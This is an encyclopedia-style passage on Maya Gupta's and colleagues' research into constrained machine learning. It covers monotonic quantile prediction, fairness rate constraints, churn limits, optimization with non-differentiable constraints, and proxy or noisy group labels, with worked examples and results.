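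A model that predicts several quantiles can produce inconsistent predictions, such as a 90% chance that a delivery will arrive within 38 minutes but only an 80% chance that it will arrive within 40. The solution was to make the desired quantile, τ, an input to a deep lattice network and require the output to increase monotonically with τ, so that the predicted time for 90% is never shorter than the time for 80%.

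To train the network, the computer draws τ at random and minimizes the pinball loss, which penalizes underestimates and overestimates differently. If τ is 0.9, underestimating a delivery time by 10 minutes gives a loss of 9, while overestimating it by 10 minutes gives a loss of 1. This pushes the prediction up until about 90% of deliveries arrive within the predicted time. The 2024 paper shows that training on all quantiles can estimate a single quantile more efficiently than training on that quantile alone.

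In the 2021 version, an ordinary neural network gave contradictory predictions at 38% of the test points in one simulation, whereas the monotonic network never did. The lattice method was best or tied for best on three of four real data sets. One of the three came from the Hoefnagel Puzzle Club, Gupta's lending library, where the task was predicting how long a member would keep a puzzle. On the fourth, wine ratings, a version of random forests was clearly better.

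Narayan and colleagues also wanted the quantiles to be accurate for particular groups, such as each of twelve regions around Beijing in an air pollution data set. They therefore added rate constraints, which required, for example, about 90% of the outcomes in each region to fall below the predicted 90% quantile. The constraints reduced the worst error for any region and quantile from 18.6 to 17.0 percentage points on new data. Rate constraints are weaker than monotonicity, which depends only on the numbers stored in the model and so holds for every input. A rate depends on the examples used to measure it, so a model can meet the constraint in training and still miss it on new data.

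## Fairness as a constraint, and Gupta's public views

In September 2017 Gupta spoke at the symposium of PAIR, Google's People + AI Research group, about how to make machine learning do what people want. This account comes from live notes on Joho the Blog, and the blogger warns that he paraphrases badly and leaves things out, so her exact wording is uncertain.

She began with the training examples, which she called machine learning's role models and the best way to control it. The model also needs the right kind of flexibility. Without a monotonicity constraint on distance, a model that recommends coffee shops may work well in Tokyo but send people in Montana many miles for coffee.

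Other goals concern whole groups of people. Gupta's examples were a model that is equally accurate in India and the United States, and a college that accepts students from both countries at the same rate. She proposed adding such goals to training as constraints. Her attitude is summarized in the notes as "Just tell us what you want and we'll do it." She also showed a case where adding such constraints reduced accuracy somewhat.

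She said that checking whether men and women get similar results requires data on gender, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and that research on doing without such labels had produced messy results. She also noted that people do not always fit categories. She thought that a model that treats the categories properly usually works for people in between, though the notes contain no evidence for this. She was optimistic about machine learning but said "we need more work on the steering wheel," and wanted controls that were easier for people to use. Her views on regulation and on larger dangers from AI do not appear in the notes.

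### Writing a goal as a rate

The method in the talk came from Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, which Gupta co-wrote. Suppose a lender's model accepts 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 15 of 50 in group B. The acceptance rates are 0.40 and 0.30. If the lender permits a gap of at most 0.05, the training problem is:

minimize error(θ), subject to p_A(θ) − p_B(θ) ≤ 0.05

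Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and p_A and p_B are the acceptance rates for groups A and B. The current gap of 0.10 breaks the constraint. Accepting three more people from group B would raise its rate to 0.36 and satisfy the constraint.

The answer can depend on which constraint is used. The 80% rule in US law requires certain decisions to favor one group at least 80% as often as the other. One more acceptance in group B would meet that rule, since 0.32 is 80% of 0.40, but would leave a gap of 0.08 between the two acceptance rates.

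The lender could also train a model without constraints and then lower the cutoff for group B. That is simpler, but the lender must know each applicant's group when using the model, and the result may be less accurate than a model trained with constraints.

Goh and colleagues tested their method on the Adult income data, requiring the model to predict high incomes for women at no less than a set fraction of the rate for men. The method was more accurate than an earlier one at every level of fairness, by up to 0.5%, and reached levels of fairness that the earlier one could not. It was also easier to control, because the user sets the ratio directly.

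### Limiting changes from an earlier model

Rate constraints can also limit churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one. In her talk, Gupta gave the example of keeping churn below 2%.

Goh and colleagues explained why this saves money. Suppose the old model is 70% accurate and the new one 75%. If they disagree on only 5% of cases and the new model is right in all of them, a dozen or so labeled examples are enough to show that it is better. If they disagree on 55% of cases, with the new model right in 30% and the old one in 25%, showing this takes nearly 1,000 examples. On a Google task with a model already in use, training with a churn constraint reduced churn without reducing accuracy.

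### Why counts defeat ordinary training

Most models learn by gradient descent, which moves each adjustable number up or down depending on the effect of a tiny change in it. This fails for acceptance rates. If the model accepts everyone who scores above zero, a tiny change shifts the scores slightly, but usually nobody crosses zero and group B's count stays at 15. The slope is then zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the numbers. When somebody does cross, the rate jumps by 0.02.

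Goh and colleagues replaced the count of acceptances with a ramp, which treats a score of −0.2 as 0.3 of an acceptance and any score of 0.5 or more as a full one. Their algorithm worked only for linear models and became slow with more than a handful of constraints. A hinge, another common substitute, is easier to optimize but has no upper limit. One applicant scoring 9.5 counts as much as ten scoring 0.5, so a model can satisfy the hinge constraint and still miss the target for actual acceptances.

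Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, found a way to use the substitute only where training needs it. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2019. Their algorithm divides training between two players in a game. One player adjusts the model, and the other decides how much weight the constraint gets. For the lender, let g(θ) = p_A(θ) − p_B(θ) − 0.05, which is positive when the model breaks the constraint, and let g̃(θ) be a smooth version of it. With weights λ₀ and λ₁ that add up to 1, the players have different aims:

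- the model player minimizes λ₀ × error(θ) + λ₁ × g̃(θ)
- the weight player maximizes λ₁ × g(θ)

At the start, g is 0.05, so the weight player moves weight onto the constraint, and the model player responds by narrowing the gap. Once the true gap falls below 0.05, g turns negative and the weight player moves weight back to the error. The weight player needs only the value of g, not its slope, so it can use true counts.

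### Why the result can be random

The players may never reach a stable solution. Once the model meets the constraint, the weight on it falls, so training favors accuracy again and the model breaks the constraint. Cotter and colleagues saw this oscillation when they trained a neural network on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending.

Training can sometimes settle on a mixture of models when it can't settle on a single one. Suppose training produces one model with 10% error and a gap of 0.10, and another with 14% error and no gap. Tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between them gives an average error of 12% and an average gap of 0.05, which is exactly the limit. Cotter and colleagues proved that a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough for a problem with m constraints.

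A random mixture of models can give two identical applicants different answers, which may itself seem unfair, and random models are harder to test. In the experiments, the best single model saved during training usually did about as well as the mixture, though the single model has no theoretical guarantee. According to dblp, Cotter, Gupta and Harikrishna Narasimhan returned to the problem in 2019 with a paper on making random classifiers deterministic.

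### How well the constraints held

The table shows results on new data for six of the seven tasks in the 2018 version. The excess is the largest amount, in percentage points, by which the model missed any constraint. The constrained results are for the small mixture of models.

| Task and goal | Error, unconstrained | Error, constrained | Excess, unconstrained | Excess, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
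| Bank marketing: similar rates across five age groups | 9.4% | 9.5% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Adult income: equal opportunity by race and gender | 14.3% | 14.3% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| COMPAS: equal opportunity by race and gender | 31.1% | 31.7% | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| Matching businesses: find 95% of true matches in each country | 15.2% | 19.8% | 23.6 | 9.0 |
| Map searches: no region less accurate than before | 31.0% | 30.0% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
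| Filtering results: lose at most 5% of the old model's correct decisions in any region | 27.6% | 32.4% | 32.3 | 1.3 |

Equal opportunity means that people whose correct label is positive get a positive prediction equally often in every group. The business task also included goals for chain and independent businesses.

The filtering task best shows the practical value of the constraints. The model already in use had an error of 39.7%. Unconstrained training cut this to 27.6%, but in at least one region the new model got wrong a large share of the cases the old model had got right. The constrained model preserved nearly all of the correct decisions it was required to keep, and still had a much lower error than the old model.

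On the Adult data, the constraint reduced the excess from 8.0 to 1.8 points in training but did not reduce it on new data, probably because the training set had only 345 Black people with high incomes. A simpler version of the algorithm, which kept the single best model, met the goal on the same test data, so the failure may have been partly due to chance. Cotter and colleagues advised users to "plan to overfit the constraints" and set stricter limits than they need.

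The evidence for the game itself is mixed. Using the hinge for both players gave a higher error on the business task (25.4%) but a smaller excess (2.8 points). Cotter and colleagues found that true counts clearly helped in training but called the overall comparison on new data inconclusive.

In a follow-up, also from 2019, Cotter, Gupta and six others gave the model player the training set and the weight player an independent dataset, so that the model could not satisfy the constraint just by memorizing examples. According to the abstract on Google Research's staff page *Serena Lutong Wang*, this significantly improved how well constraints held on new data. Wang, who joined Google Research in 2016 to work with Gupta, co-wrote this paper and most of Gupta's other work on fairness. Heinrich Jiang co-wrote both game papers. Gupta, Wang, Narasimhan and Cotter later extended the approach to rankings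 by comparing pairs of items.

### When group labels are missing or wrong

All these methods require data on who belongs to which group. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) tested whether a related "proxy" grouping could be used when that data is missing. They added one adjustment per proxy group to trained models, then measured fairness for the real groups. They aimed for accurate coverage, meaning that the share of each group the model selects matches the share whose correct label is positive.

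One model recommended local businesses, and the real groups were small, medium and large businesses. Using the number of customer photos as a proxy for size cut the average coverage error from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the true sizes cut the error to 0.3 points.

On the Adult data, adjusting for gender reduced the coverage error across races from 3.7 to 2.2 points, about as much as adjusting for race itself. This fits Gupta's remark in the talk that making a model fairer by gender may also make it fairer by race. But gender was a much weaker proxy for race when the goal was equal opportunity. Adjusting for gender reduced the racial error only from 8.7 to 8.5, while adjusting for race reduced it to 4.7.

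Even correct labels do not help if groups are too small. In a test with 24 languages, adjusting for each language removed the coverage error on the training data but raised it from 24.0 to 25.3 points on new data.

Sometimes group labels exist but contain mistakes. Suppose the lender's records show 40 of 100 people accepted in group A and 18 of 50 in group B, a permissible gap of 0.04. If five accepted people listed in B really belong to A, and five rejected people listed in A really belong to B, the true acceptance rates are 0.45 and 0.26, a gap of 0.19.

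Wang, Guo and colleagues proved a limit on this damage in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020). If mistakes leave a group's size unchanged, the model can miss that group's constraint by at most the share of its members with wrong labels. In the example, that is 0.10 for group B. The team, which included Gupta and Wang's doctoral adviser, Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, also developed two ways to protect the true groups.

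The first method requires the model to meet the constraint for every possible group that differs from the recorded one by no more than a given amount. This is safe but may reduce accuracy by guarding against unlikely mistakes. The second method uses a small data set with both true and recorded labels to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs. It can also link different kinds of groups, such as country of residence and language spoken at home. In two case studies, both methods met the constraints for the true groups on average, while treating the recorded labels as correct did not.

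*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) also measures unfairness without true group labels, by correcting for the mistakes of models that guess people's groups. In one COMPAS test, the guesses were only 69% accurate, and the correction cut the error in the measured gap between groups from 44% to 22%. The correction works best with at least three guessing models whose mistakes are independent.

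### Monotonicity as an ethical rule

A model can have equal acceptance rates and still treat individuals absurdly. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) used monotonicity constraints to enforce moral rules. The Glass Box team had developed these constraints mainly to improve predictions. The approach is deontological because it requires the model to follow rules, whereas rate constraints apply to the model's results.

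They considered two rules. The first is that a model should not penalize good attributes. A model that scores résumés, for example, may learn age discrimination from its training data and mark people down for having more experience. The second is that a model should favor the less fortunate when everything else is equal, for example by giving a sicker patient higher priority for a transplant. Their other examples include larger fines for parking illegally for longer, no harsher penalties for juveniles than for adults, and more pay for a babysitter who works longer.

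Their main demonstration used 19,064 records to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam from college grades and a law school admission test (LSAT) score. For students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network predicted a better chance of passing with a grade average of 2.7 than with 3.5. For students with a 2.5 average, it predicted a better chance with an LSAT score of 10 than with 15. Another common type of model, based on decision trees, made similar errors.

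A simpler model with monotonicity constraints on both inputs could not make such errors. Its test accuracy was 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for both the neural network and the same simple model without constraints. Accuracy also hardly changed on the two other data sets. Such constraints may reduce measured accuracy when the test data contain the same discrimination as the training data, but a lower score then does not necessarily mean a worse model.

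The rules for individuals do not guarantee fair results for groups. Suppose one state funds 80% of its poor schools and 70% of its rich ones, while another funds 30% and 20%. Poor schools do better than rich ones in both states. But if 90% of poor schools are in the second state and 90% of rich ones are in the first, the national rates are 35% for poor schools and 65% for rich ones. Wang and Gupta proved a limit on such reversals, but it depends on how differently the groups are distributed. In this example, it only ensures that the rich schools' rate is at most nine times the poor schools'.

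Conversely, a model with equal group rates can break the individual rule by any amount, so Wang and Gupta presented the two approaches as complementary. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists correcting violations of social norms among the recognized uses of monotonicity constraints, and uses shape constraints to correct medical predictions that conflict with doctors' experience.

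### Who chooses the goal

One objection to all this work is that choosing a fairness measure is a social judgment, which optimization cannot settle. For example, suppose the 40 people the lender accepts in group A and the 15 in group B are exactly those who would repay. The model then makes no mistakes and satisfies equal opportunity, yet it exceeds the permitted gap of 0.05. To meet that limit, the lender would have to reject some people who would repay or accept some who would not.

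Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether the labels are reliable. If the records reflect past discrimination, some of the apparent mistakes may be corrections. Monotonicity constraints raise the same question. The Glass Box team had earlier required its Adult model to follow the gender wage gap, and the same method could just as easily enforce the opposite rule.

Gupta and her coauthors accept this objection in their papers. Gupta and colleagues wrote that their use of "fair" did not endorse any particular policy, and Cotter and colleagues called fairness "a complex moral and policy problem." In the talk, Gupta likewise held that users should say what they want and engineers should supply the means.

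That division of labor is reasonable, but some goals have consequences that only an engineer is likely to foresee. Gupta and colleagues found that equal accuracy, the first fairness goal in her talk, tends to lower every group's accuracy toward that of the hardest group. A rule that no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate is easier to satisfy when the overall rate is higher, so training may raise it. Users therefore need advice as well as tools, and Gupta told the symposium that the best way to help practitioners was to work next to them.

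It also matters who the user is, because a lender that specifies the goal has different interests from the applicants. Wang later studied a related problem with Jordan and Katrina Ligett in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (2025), which is about regulators and online platforms that must choose measures but know less than the people or firms they evaluate. According to the abstract, those being evaluated prefer to reveal measures that single out the hardest tasks and conceal those that single out the easiest.
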